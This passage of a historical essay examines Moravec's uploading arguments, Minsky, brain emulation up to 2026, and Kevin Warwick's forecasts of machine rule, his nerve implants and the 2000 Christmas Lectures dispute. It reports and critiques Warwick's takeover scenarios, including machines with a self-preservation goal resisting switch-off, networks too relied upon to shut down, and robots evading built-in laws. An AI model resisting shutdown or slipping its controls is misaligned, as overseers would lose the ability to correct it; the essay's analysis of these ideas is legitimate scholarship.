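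The mind would therefore have to leave the brain, and Moravec describes an operation that would move it while the patient is awake. A robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain's surface, where they map the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer, feeds it the same inputs as the living tissue, and adjusts it until its outputs match. The patient then presses a button, which makes electrodes send the program's output to the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's own. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and goes on to the next. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient opens their eyes in a new one.

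The button reassures the patient but proves little. If the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference, whether or not their experience has lost anything.

Once inside the computer, the person could think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies and travel by laser beam. They could also swap memories and skills with others, which Moravec thought they would have an overwhelming incentive to do. He predicted that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences", so even a person who kept up with the machines would eventually merge into a common pool of memories. Vinge feared that a greatly enlarged mind would lose touch with the person it had been.

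### Whether the copy is the person

The strongest objection to uploading is that it makes a new person who merely believes they are the old one. If the process destroys the original, it kills someone, and the copy's survival does not help them. Moravec raised this objection himself and attributed it to a belief in body identity, the view that a person is the stuff of which a body is made. He held instead that a person is a pattern and the process that runs on it. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote, dismissing the rest as "mere jelly."

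Moravec compared a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" may appear in thousands of books, but it is still one message, and it survives until the last copy and the last memory of it are gone. Likewise, two copies of a person are one person at the moment of copying and become two as their experiences diverge. Destroying one copy immediately would therefore be no loss, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

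The comparison illustrates Moravec's belief but does little to support it. We can count either messages or the books that contain them, and his opponents think people are more like the books. By his own rule about divergence, an original who survives the scan soon becomes a separate person from the copy and gains nothing from it. Only a scan that kills the original would avoid this. Moravec dismissed the fear of such a death as "an evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past".

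His better argument is the operation itself. Because the surgeon works layer by layer, no second person is ever left behind, and it is hard to name the layer at which the patient dies. But a quick scan that destroys the brain would produce exactly the same program, so anyone who accepts the slow operation and rejects the quick scan has to explain why speed matters.

Other critics doubt that the program would be much like the patient, or that anyone could write it. Bess, in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, argues that human consciousness depends on a human body and social life, so a machine might be conscious without being recognisably human. *Pattern Identity*, an essay in the online Anarchist Library, argues that advocates of uploading offer a theory of identity when they need evidence that uploading is possible.

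### The rocket stage

In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic implications of his robots. Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and said that what mattered in the long run was what was left over. Dery said he would not equate extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society, and Moravec replied that he would.

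*The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) quotes the exchange. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of the Extropians, thought Moravec had been playing devil's advocate, but he still saw the remark as showing a "dismissive, dangerous attitude" towards those who could not take the next step. He could not reconcile it with Max More's promise that superior beings would be benevolent, and he considered this contradiction the movement's core weakness. Moravec was a significant figure in the movement. He contributed *The Age of Robots* to the Extropy Institute's first conference in 1994, and his 1998 paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

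*Mind Children* had already provoked strong reactions outside the movement. According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed it for The New York Review of Books in 1990 and twice used the word "horrific". He granted that anyone who believes thinking is only computation seems bound to conclude that robots will supersede humanity, but he denied that thinking is only computation. Bill Joy, who discussed *Robot* in 2000, found the forecast credible and therefore wanted to stop the research.

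### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion from different premises. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an essay for *Scientific American*, is mainly about death and the limits of the brain. Minsky observed that medicine had raised average lifespans but not the maximum, which seemed fixed near 115 years. He argued that a longer life would be of limited use anyway, because people learn so slowly. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on memory and found that nobody retained more than about 2 bits a second for long. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

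Minsky proposed adding devices to the brain, perhaps through millions of electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins its two halves, and eventually replacing every part of it. He relied on nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could assemble a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. Minsky estimated that the brain has around a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the same machines would need more than a day to make even one part per synapse. Finding out what to build would be much harder than assembling it. Minsky thought a copy needed to reproduce only enough of each part's function to have the right effects on the other parts, but nobody knew how much was enough.

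Asked whether machines would replace us, Minsky said that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them", and that he preferred Moravec's attitude. Robots would inherit the Earth, Minsky wrote, "but they will be our children". His answer treats two different futures as one. In one, engineers build new minds and the old ones die out. In the other, a living person gradually becomes a machine and is still there to enjoy the result, and only this future would help someone who fears displacement.

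### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, a model of how its cells behave and a computer to run them on. Computers have advanced much further than the maps. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. The simulation treats neurons as nearly identical units and leaves out most of their chemistry, so it is far from a copy of any particular fly's mind.

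Mammals are much harder. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The human brain, at Moravec's figure of 1,500 cubic centimetres, is 1.5 million times as large. The researchers recorded the activity of many of the neurons while the mouse was alive, but they had to kill it and cut the tissue into thin slices to trace the wiring. No instrument can read the wiring of a living brain in enough detail to replace it, as the surgeon's hand does in *Mind Children*. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one, although a computer with the power Moravec thought equal to a human brain had been on sale for nearly two years.

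## Kevin Warwick's warning of machine rule and his implants, 1997 to 2002

Kevin Warwick, who became professor of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in people and machines) at the University of Reading in 1988, wanted to keep the biological brain and connect it to computers. Moravec, by contrast, thought that people could keep up with machines only by leaving the biological brain behind. Warwick was the only one of the main writers of the 1990s to try out his idea on his own body, and his two implants are the closest the period came to an experimental test of the enhancement argument.

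Warwick had personal reasons for taking implants seriously. In Tom Abram's interview *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), he recalls that his father's agoraphobia was so severe that he could not leave the room. When Warwick was about eight, surgeons removed a small part of his father's brain, and the illness went away. Warwick concluded that small changes to the brain can greatly change who somebody is. At 16 he left school for an apprenticeship with the telephone service, and decades later he thought communication would be the most important use of an implant.

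### The case for machine rule

Warwick's *March of the Machines*, subtitled *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, came out on 6 March 1997. The next day he summarised its case in a Times Higher article, *Come in humans, your time is up*. He argued that people dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent than anything else on it, even though many animals are stronger or faster. He predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people and therefore dominate them, even if they never became conscious or thought as humans do.

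One of Warwick's own examples weakens the claim that superior intelligence brings power. He imagined the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brainpower, and thought that people could probably drop it into the Thames one night and sleep soundly afterwards. If so, machines would need more than superior intelligence to gain power. They would also need some means of acting on the world and some protection against their makers.

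Warwick argued that an intelligent network would have no single body to destroy, because its intelligence would be spread over a wide area. Without physical means of action, it could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade. But an intelligent military network built to answer attacks automatically might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy also had an intelligent system. Machines would then direct the war and use people as pawns.

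Warwick answered the objection that people can always switch a machine off. He said that doing so in a war would leave one's own side defenceless, and that the internet was already too big to switch off and people were too dependent on it. His reasons suggest that switching off would be harmful rather than impossible, and they apply to an electricity grid as much as to an intelligent machine. But the harm is a serious obstacle, because people who depend on a system too much to switch it off have to live with what it does. They can become that dependent long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

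Warwick concluded that people must be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. The article does not explain why machines would want slaves. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition in the journal *Kybernetes*, reports that Warwick saw the danger in machines that are given, or evolve, a goal of self-preservation. He had in mind trading networks that act too fast for human checks, and autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles. A machine with that goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, but no obvious reason to farm people, let alone to hunt them for sport or stage gladiatorial combats, which Andrew says the book also suggests.

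Andrew noticed that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. That makes it true by definition that the more intelligent party dominates, but it also means Warwick can no longer prove that machines are becoming more intelligent by pointing to their memory or their skill at chess. Andrew also objected to Warwick's comparison of the human brain, which has little room to grow, with machine networks that can expand indefinitely. A group of rebellious machines would face people working together with all the machines that were still loyal, so Andrew found a takeover rather less likely. People would need no enhancement beyond the ordinary use of computers to work with machines in this way.

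### From a treaty to an implant

The Times Higher article offers no remedy and ends with the advice to enjoy being top dog while it lasts. But in the book, according to the publisher's description, Warwick saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty". Such a treaty would work like arms control and makes sense only if governments can still hold the machines back.

Warwick was already thinking about enhancement in September 1995, when he told the annual meeting of the British Association, which promotes science to the public, that people would be left behind "unless we work out ways of clipping extra power on to our brains". Connor (1995) reported the remark for The Independent in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. Warwick recalled that in 1996 or 1997, around the time the book appeared, he and his colleagues began to discuss putting a chip into a person.

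After the first operation, in August 1998, Warwick presented the chip as a step towards keeping up with machines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* quotes him as crediting the idea to "a school of thought" that people could keep up through silicon implants that helped their intelligence. He had found this "a bit science-fictiony" and decided to see how far he could get. He was bolder a year later in Salon's *Professor cyborg*, where he describes his work on increasing human brainpower as done "with a view to maybe save the world" and calls it a race against time.

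Warwick's fullest statement of the argument is *Cyborg 1.0* (2000), the cover story of the February issue of *Wired*. He opens by saying that he was born human, but that this was "an accident of fate" which people have the power to change. He argues that linking people directly to intelligent machines would harness the machines' intelligence and create superhumans, and that without such links people would become second-class citizens. He no longer mentions a treaty. He promises only a chance for humans "to hang in there a bit longer", which is all a one-off enhancement could offer. That December, *Slaves of the machines* (2000), Sian Griffiths's review of his next book, *QI*, in Times Higher Education, summed up his view that turning ourselves into cyborgs is "our only hope".

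The dates Warwick gave for the machines' arrival varied widely:

| Source | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Connor, September 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking abilities within 50 years | By 2045 |
| Publisher's description of *March of the Machines*, 1997 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans in 10 years | 2007 |
| Salon, 1999 | Computers have roughly the power of human brains in 20 to 30 years | 2019 to 2029 |
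| *Cyborg 1.0*, February 2000 | Machines are more intelligent than people "later this century" | By 2100 |

Some of the variation comes from the wording, since matching some abilities is easier than matching all of them. The ten-year figure was badly wrong, and may also partly reflect the publisher's wish to sell books. The forecast in Salon has held up best, at least for hardware, because by Moravec's estimate a computer as powerful as a brain went on sale in 2025. Warwick did not say how he arrived at any of these dates. In *QI* he described intelligence as having many dimensions and no agreed measure. If that is right, there may be no single date when machines match humans, and no single quantity for an implant to raise.

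### The Seven Dwarfs

Warwick's evidence from his own laboratory was a set of small wheeled robots called the Seven Dwarfs. According to Andrew, they learned to avoid obstacles and looked for a charging station when they needed one. Later versions exchanged simple signals, behaved as a group and improved over successive generations by a process modelled on natural evolution. In 1998 one of the robots learned to drive around its pen in Reading and then, over the internet, trained another robot in Buffalo, New York, to do the same. Salon reports that the Guinness Book of Records listed this as a first for robots.

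Warwick took the demonstration to show that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". That was true of their individual movements, which nobody had written out in advance, but people had set the task and decided what counted as doing it well. The robots were evidence that a learning machine can do things its makers did not foresee, but they did not support the forecast that machines would soon be more intelligent than people. According to Andrew, Warwick acknowledged an enormous gulf between the Dwarfs and any machine that could challenge humanity. His publishers were less careful. In 1997 Century said his robots had the brainpower of a wasp, and the University of Illinois Press, which published *March of the Machines* in America in 2004, described robots that communicated "in their own language".

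A failure in Warwick's department is a better example of unforeseen behaviour. Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, describes Rogerr, a waist-high metal dome on wheels that was supposed to follow Warwick around a half-marathon by tracking infrared signals from a pack on his waist. When the whistle went, it set off in the opposite direction and fell over a kerb, because infrared rays from the sun had disrupted its tracking. Warwick told Abram that the robot had been trying to get within two metres of the sun. It was following its instructions, but its builders had not thought of the sun. A machine with almost no intelligence can therefore depart from its makers' intentions, although one as limited as Rogerr cannot depart far from them.

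### The capsule of August 1998

On 24 August 1998 Warwick's family doctor, George Boulos, inserted a glass capsule into Warwick's upper left arm. Swain gives its length as 23 mm, while *Upgrading Humans via Implants* (Warwick, 2008) gives 22 mm. The first attempt to sterilise a capsule, in boiling water, had blown it to pieces, so the next one was heated in an oven and Warwick took antibiotics.

The capsule was a radio-frequency identification device, of the kind companies now use to track goods. It had no battery, but when Warwick passed a doorway fitted with a transmitter, a coil in the capsule picked up enough power for a chip to send out an identifying number. The department's computer recognised the number and opened the door, switched on the lights or greeted him with "Hello, Professor Warwick". It also recorded where he was. Putting the capsule in his arm was practical because he could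 wave the arm about if the signal was weak.

Boulos removed the capsule after nine days. It had worked as intended, but it was not connected to Warwick's nerves and would have opened the doors whether or not he was conscious. The building's computer did all the processing and already tracked people who carried smart cards, so a card in his pocket would have had the same effect. If a cyborg is a being that is part living body and part machine, people with heart pacemakers had been cyborgs for decades before Warwick called himself the world's first, and their machines did more for them.

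Warwick thought the most interesting result was how he felt. He came to feel as close to the computer as a Siamese twin, and when Boulos removed the capsule it was "as though a friend had just died". He told Salon that linking up your brain in this way changes who you are. But the capsule was not connected to his brain, so his attachment to the computer cannot have come from his brain exchanging signals with it. It probably came from having doors open for him for nine days and knowing that the capsule was the reason.

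### The electrode array of 2002

The second implant did reach the nerves. In *Cyborg 1.0* Warwick had planned to wrap a collar of electrodes around the nerves in his upper arm, with a glass capsule beside it to relay the signals. He told Abram that the team found the electronics would be about the size of a cigarette packet, and a surgeon refused to implant anything bigger than a cigarette lighter. The team therefore left the electronics outside the body and ran wires through the skin. They also replaced the collar with a device from Utah that looks like a tiny hairbrush, with an electrode at the tip of each of its 100 silicon spikes. According to Warwick, its developers had tried it in the nerves of chickens, and he had to sign a note promising not to use it in human studies.

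On 14 March 2002, surgeons at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford used compressed air to fire the array into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, close to the wrist, in a two-hour operation. This nerve controls some of the muscles that move the hand and carries sensations from part of it. The array was 4 mm square, with electrodes 1.5 mm long. Selim and Drinkell (2002), in *The Bionic Connection*, counted 22 wires leading from it, which suggests that most of the 100 electrodes were not in use. In Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002), Warwick put the cost of the project at well over £500,000 and mentioned that some critics expected the electrodes to pick up only an average mish-mash of signals.

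A week after the operation, the bioengineer Nick Donaldson of University College London dismissed the project in New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002). He doubted that a few weeks of tests could produce any useful neuroscience. Philip Kennedy, who had put electrodes into the brains of paralysed patients, told Selim and Drinkell that the field was so new that any observation was important, especially one made on a human being.

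The results support Kennedy. In *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Archives of Neurology, 2003), Warwick, Gasson and colleagues report that Warwick controlled an artificial hand through the implant. Sensors in the hand detected how hard it was gripping and whether the object was slipping, and the implant passed this information to his nerve as pulses of current. Blindfolded, he gripped an object with the right amount of force. He then did the same from Columbia University in New York while the hand was in Reading, with the signals travelling both ways over the internet.

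Warwick also steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand. The chair's controller cycled through the possible movements, and a signal from his nerve stopped it at the one he wanted. This shows that a computer can recognise a simple command in a living nerve quickly enough to be useful. But choosing one of four directions conveys only two bits, and he could have pushed a joystick with the same hand. The people who stand to benefit are those who cannot use a joystick, and many of them would need electrodes further up the nervous system because their injuries stop commands from reaching the arm.

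### A sense of distance

For another experiment, the team fitted ultrasonic sensors to a baseball cap. As an object came closer, the array stimulated the nerve more often, up to a maximum rate at 30 cm. Blindfolded, Warwick walked around a cluttered laboratory without bumping into things, though more slowly than usual. He could keep a steady distance from a board that a colleague moved towards him, and he was frightened when somebody brought an object up quickly.

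Warwick took several weeks to learn to recognise the pulses, or about six weeks by his account in a talk (Warwick, 2007). He then took only five or six minutes to learn to judge distance with them. This supports Vinge's suggestion that the brain can adapt to imprecisely placed electrodes, at least for one healthy man of 48 and one very simple signal.

This result has the best claim of any from 2002 to be an enhancement, since people do not normally sense ultrasound. But the implant may not have been necessary. Warwick acknowledged that one can convert such signals into something the ordinary senses can handle, such as a picture, and said that he wanted to find out what would happen if he bypassed those senses. He could have sensed how close the wall was with a band that vibrated against his skin. The philosopher Neil Levy argued more generally in *Cyborgs r us* (2004) that people could just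 as well carry or wear most of the useful tools that a cyborg might have built in. Even an excellent sense of distance would have given Warwick more information about the laboratory without improving his ability to reason about it.

### The pulses from Irena

The experiment that mattered most to Warwick took place on 10 June 2002. Boulos pushed electrodes into a nerve in the arm of Warwick's wife, Irena, for that day only. When she moved her hand, the electrodes picked up the nerve's activity, and a computer turned it into a digital signal. The signal went over the internet to a second computer, which relayed it by radio to the array in Warwick's arm. He felt a tingle like a mild electric shock. If she moved her hand three times, he felt three pulses. The link also worked in the other direction. Simon Collins reported in the New Zealand Herald that Irena described the feeling as a bolt of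 lightning running down her palm.

In *I, Cyborg*, the book he published that August, Warwick described the moment as the most thrilling of the project. The literary scholar Peter Otto (2008), in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, points out that the two directions worked several minutes apart and that Warwick could not be sure whether Irena was moving her hand when he felt the pulses. Otto adds that Warwick later admitted she had been in pain while he was shouting with delight, a difference they would have noticed if they had really shared their feelings.

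Warwick's link carried signals from one arm to another, but in 2006 he called it the first purely electronic communication "from brain to brain", as quoted in Defense One's *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (2014). In a University of Southampton announcement, Christopher James, who tried to connect two brains directly in 2009, credited Warwick with communication through the nervous system and claimed true brain-to-brain communication for his own experiment. *Thought communication and control* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2004), the technical paper on Warwick's link, more modestly describes "a first step using radiotelegraphy", which is a fair comparison.

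The link between Warwick and his wife was slow. If a person can open and close a hand twice a second, and each half-second either contains a pulse or does not, the link carries at most two bits a second. At five bits a letter, a five-letter word takes more than twelve seconds. The link Vinge had in mind for stroke victims would have been at least fifty times as fast as Warwick's, and ordinary speech would also have been faster.

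Better electrodes would raise the speed, but an electrode in the arm would still be limited by what the median nerve carries. It carries commands from the brain to the hand and sensations from the hand to the brain, but not memories, arguments or plans. The neuroscientist John Chapin, who had used brain implants to steer rats, told Selim and Drinkell that even an electrode in the brain would not make thought-to-thought communication possible. He said that simple movements have a definite place in the motor cortex, but abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout the brain. Warwick replied that such communication might be extremely difficult, but that nobody could know it was impossible, since the brain adapts so well to new information. He had learned to use the pulses from his implant, which gave his argument some support, but noticing a pulse is much simpler than receiving an idea.

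In *Cyborg 1.0* Warwick had also hoped to record happiness, pain and the effects of a glass of wine, and play them back the next day. The closest he came was jewellery that Irena wore, which changed from blue to red when the implant detected signs that he was excited.

The trial ended on 18 June, after 96 days, when surgeons removed the array because the wires through Warwick's skin were wearing out. He had suffered no infection and no noticeable loss of feeling or movement, and later tests found no lasting harm.

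### What an implant would have to do

The trial showed that an electrode array could stay in a human nerve for three months, pick up simple commands and deliver simple sensations. Doctors have used all of these capabilities. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* reports that in 2006 a team at Brown University enabled a 25-year-old paralysed man to move a cursor using an implant in his brain, and the company Neuralink later also began with paralysed patients. But in 2019 Warwick told Abram that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet carried out another such enhancement experiment, which surprised him.

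None of the experiments in the trial tried to make Warwick more intelligent, so they did not test the main claim of the enhancement argument. He expected greater intelligence to come from a connection between the brain and a computer. In *Cyborg 1.0* he asks whether people will need to learn mathematics, or remember anything, if they can call up a computer by thinking. In that case the computer does the mathematics, and the person gets the answer a little sooner than with a keyboard. The person contributes by choosing what to ask and what to do with the answer. As with the centaurs in chess, the person has to make these choices better than the machine would, and a faster connection does not improve the person's judgment.

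Warwick's proposal is also hard to reconcile with his own account of the danger. In 1997 he had warned that people were too dependent on networks to switch them off. A person who relied on a network for memory and calculation would be more dependent on it than anyone was in 1997, and Warwick expected that he might find it impossible to give up his second implant. Collins quotes from *I, Cyborg*, which imagines most human brains linked to a global computer network fifty years ahead. People use the network's memory and intellectual power by thinking, and in return it "calls on its cyborg nodes for information or to carry out a task". This future is hard to distinguish from the outcome he wanted to prevent.

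Warwick's own dates also put the network of enhanced people at least two decades after the machines it was supposed to keep up with. In 1999 he expected computers to match the brain between 2019 and 2029, but fifty years from the publication of *I, Cyborg* is 2052.

### Cyborgs and the people left behind

Warwick did not expect cyborgs to protect ordinary people. He reasoned in *Cyborg 1.0* that morals come from how people deal with one another, so someone who had merged with a machine might come to value the machine above a human life. He thought cyborgs would probably "look down on humans who have yet to 'evolve'", just as humans have always valued themselves above other forms of life. He told Scientific American that people who refused implants would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now.

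In 1995 Warwick had used the same comparison to explain why people should fear machines. He told the British Association that we are not generous to less intelligent animals, so we cannot rely on intelligent robots to be generous to us. If the comparison is sound, it is an argument against cyborgs as well as machines, because most people would end up as cattle whichever of them won. If a more intelligent being can instead treat the less intelligent decently, there is less reason to fear the machines. One could reply that cyborgs would begin with human loyalties, but Warwick could not easily do so, because he had told Salon that a cyborg's values and judgement would change.

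Warwick therefore offered individuals a way to end up on the winning side, but did not claim it would save everyone. He returned to the ethics in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), and in *Upgrading Humans via Implants* he asked whether research should continue if it might leave people without implants subservient to those who had them. He answered mainly with more questions, ending with whether an enhanced reader would have a problem "witnessing the funeral of humankind". He suggested nothing to protect people without implants, whereas Moravec had at least proposed that enhanced people should give up their vote and leave the Earth.

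### Warwick and transhumanism

Warwick was in substance a transhumanist, who wanted new senses and new ways of thinking for their own sake as well as for defence. But he came to these views through engineering and science fiction, and there is little sign that the Extropians' debates shaped them. In RISING's *Why Upgrading Your Cybernetics Is Set To Become Like Buying The Latest Smartphone*, he said that he had always felt included by transhumanists and by "grinders", people who fit themselves with home-made implants, and had been "taken in by them as part of that scene". He sounds more like someone the movement adopted than one of its founders. His 2007 talk appeared in a journal of Terasem, a transhumanist organisation.

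Warwick's influence on people who want implants is easier to see. The review article *Human enhancement through the lens of experimental and speculative neurotechnologies* dates the rise of enhancement implants to the capsule he had implanted in 1998. It then discusses artists such as Moon Ribas, whose implants let her feel earthquakes around the world.

Warwick disagreed with Moravec about uploading. He told RISING that a machine brain thinks differently from a human one, so even if people could one day download their consciousness, it would be "the most traumatic thing imaginable". The cyborgs he envisioned would keep their biological brains, including their slow neurons.

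## British AI researchers against Warwick's Christmas Lectures, 2000

Every winter the Royal Institution in London puts on a series of science lectures for young people, which the physicist Michael Faraday started in 1825. The Institution chose Warwick as its lecturer for 2000, when Channel 4 broadcast the series. British AI researchers had mostly left his warnings of machine rule unanswered, but some objected in public now that he was going to present their subject to children on national television.

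The lectures included a mild form of the enhancement argument. The producers, Windfall Films, ask in their description, *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, whether humans are "being left behind" by the robots they have built. According to a summary on the television database TheTVDB (2020), the last lecture covered the danger of giving robots too much power and how far people could go with cyborgs. But in *The race to control the robot*, an article for teachers, Warwick promised that children who grew up with computers and robots would "control what happens to us all", whereas in 1997 he had told adults to be ready for a life of slavery.

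### The society's statement

The first lecture took place on 14 December. A week later, Simon Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, set out the criticisms made by the committee of Britain's largest and oldest AI organisation, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. The committee mainly objected that Warwick's opinions were "far removed from the majority view in AI". It did not regard him as a spokesman for the subject, and thought that giving him such influence endangered the public perception of science.

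The committee compared Warwick to an astrologer. Colton used the word "computologers" for people who exploit computer science to tell fortunes, as astrologers do with astronomy. He also applied it to Penrose, who says that computers will never be intelligent, so the committee was objecting to confident forecasts either way about whether machines would become intelligent. It also objected that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have worked as well as his 1998 implant, and that the stunt trivialised important devices such as pacemakers.

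Colton wrote that, to discourage people such as Warwick, AI researchers refrain from predicting the long-term future of their field and work instead on automating particular tasks, such as proving theorems and harmonising melodies. This policy is respectable, but it weakens an appeal to the majority view. Researchers who decline to say where AI is heading can fairly complain that Warwick lacks evidence. They have less ground for saying that most of them think he is wrong, and the committee cited no poll. The committee also did not keep strictly to the policy. *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000), the Times Higher Education news report that accompanied the statement, mentions that members were considering a "robots won't rule" conference, and the claim that robots won't rule is itself a long-term prediction.

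### The Royal Institution's defence

The Royal Institution had received 28 complaints. Its director of operations, Alan Winter, told Times Higher Education that a number of them looked remarkably similar, and that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". If somebody had circulated a draft, the total is a poor guide to how many people had objected independently, though that would not make the complaint wrong.

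Winter called Warwick a respected academic and a good communicator, and said the lectures were meant to enthuse young people, not to showcase his research. Susan Greenfield, who headed the Institution, had sounded less sure in her standard letter to complainants, printed in The Register's *Waking up to Warwick*. She wrote that their messages had caused her "great concern" but that she could not reverse the decision. She also pointed out that lecturers often spoke outside their own field, as she had on language. That point reasonably answers critics who thought Warwick's research too weak, but it makes billing him as an expert on AI harder to justify. Members of the SSAISB committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator about that description, but decided against it.

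Warwick dismissed the criticism, saying that the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". Ralph Rayner, who went to all of them with his youngest son, found them balanced and thought-provoking. In a letter published on 12 January 2001 as *A Christmas cheer*, he regretted that academics seemed to criticise any scientist who reached a wide audience.

Rayner had seen the lectures, whereas the committee had published its statement before Channel 4 showed any of them. But Colton had thought Warwick probably would not frighten the children. He worried that the lectures would lend authority to claims Warwick made elsewhere, and they would lend more if they were good.

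### The Register's campaign

The Register, an often mocking British technology news site, had been questioning Warwick's claims for more than a year. In autumn 1999, other outlets were reporting that a chip in his arm would soon control the arm's movements. Two of the site's staff had doubts, and when Warwick did not answer their questions, they published *World's first cyborg* and asked readers for help. According to the site's article *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg*, cybernetics academics responded with "reams of evidence" against him. The site then listed his failed experiments and reported moves to drop him from the British Association's list of spokespeople. It also questioned his claim to have published over 300 papers, because a search had found fewer than 50. Its nickname for him, Captain Cyborg, later appeared in a national newspaper, in the headline of The Independent's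 review *I, Cyborg, by Kevin Warwick*.

Some people who wrote to The Register thought Warwick was harming them. A former student with a degree in cybernetics and computer science from Reading described a job interview with someone who had read Warwick's books and thought cybernetics was science fiction. The student planned to remove "cybernetics" from his CV. The letter is anonymous, and a site campaigning against Warwick selected it, but it describes a specific harm that the committee had mentioned only in general terms.

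Some transhumanists were also worried. In *Robotics and Bad Press*, a message to the Extropians' email list in September 2000, E. Shaun Russell called Warwick a "glutton for the media" and feared that the public would associate transhumanism with his stunts.

Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex compared Warwick to the people who strapped feathered wings to their arms and jumped off towers, long before engineers made serious progress in flight. The Register repeated the comparison in 2001 and questioned what use a small electrical signal sent to an arm could be. Warwick's 2002 experiment with the artificial hand showed one use.

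### Publicity, experiments and the forecast

Warwick's critics often treated three separate complaints as one: that he courted publicity, that his experiments were poor and that his forecast was wrong. Plenty of evidence supports the first. Green (2002), in *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg*, observed that Warwick could have shown his nerve signals crossing the internet to a robot arm on the other side of the office, but flew to New York because it made a better photo opportunity. Someone who seeks publicity may still be right about machines, so this habit matters mainly where people had to take Warwick's word, as they did with the dates he gave for the machines' arrival.

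Green also asked why Warwick thought that the motor neurons in a person's arm carried moods. This is a good objection to the implants, and therefore to the claim that enhancement would let people keep up with intelligent machines. But it is no reason to worry less about the machines, because if they are coming, the failure of the implants leaves people with one defence fewer.

Only the complaint about the forecast bears on whether machines could become dangerous, and the critics gave the fewest reasons for it. In *Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts*, The Register announced with delight that Mark Bishop, from Warwick's own department, would give a talk arguing that computers cannot become conscious. But Warwick's forecast did not depend on machines being conscious, so machines could still become dangerous even if Bishop was right.

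Mark Humphrys, an AI researcher at Dublin City University, rejected both Penrose's view that AI is impossible and Warwick's view that it is easy in *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, his notes for a London talk in February 2000 (Humphrys, 2000). He thought researchers would have to understand animal minds before they could properly define concepts such as language and consciousness. He also suggested that most human intelligence resides in culture, including other people, books and machines. He argued that humans had two million years of "peace and quiet" to develop their cultures by trial and error, whereas artificial minds would have to develop theirs on a planet already full of people. He wondered whether there would be a robotic chimpanzee by 2100, and did not expect people to become AIs until the middle of the third millennium.

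Humphrys had a good point about culture but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The language models of the 2020s did not have to develop a culture of their own, because their makers trained them on what people had already written. His other objection has held up better. He complained that Warwick imagined a totalitarian society but never explained why people would give up freedom and democracy just because a new technology existed. Warwick's best answer was that people might come to depend on the machines too much to switch them off.

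Ridicule of Warwick could also lead critics to dismiss a sensible warning. In January 2001 the BBC asked him about an armed guard robot from Thailand. It consisted of a gun and a small camera on a movable platform, and it could fire at will or wait for an order over the internet. He replied that things can always go wrong, and that robots would find ways round built-in laws like Asimov's. A machine that decides for itself when to shoot is dangerous even if it has very little intelligence, but The Register's *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* (2001) cited his reply as another reason for the BBC to be ashamed of quoting him.

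### The majority view, measured

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, a fellow of the society that had objected to Warwick, gave the Royal Institution's December 2023 lectures on AI, according to AISB's *Public Engagement Archives* (2023). By then researchers had begun to measure the majority view. In an early poll by Müller and Bostrom, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

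Much larger surveys followed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They asked each respondent about human extinction in one of three wordings, chosen at random. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers and let them name their main worry in their own words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks. The newest figures come from a standing panel of AI experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

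| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 | Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
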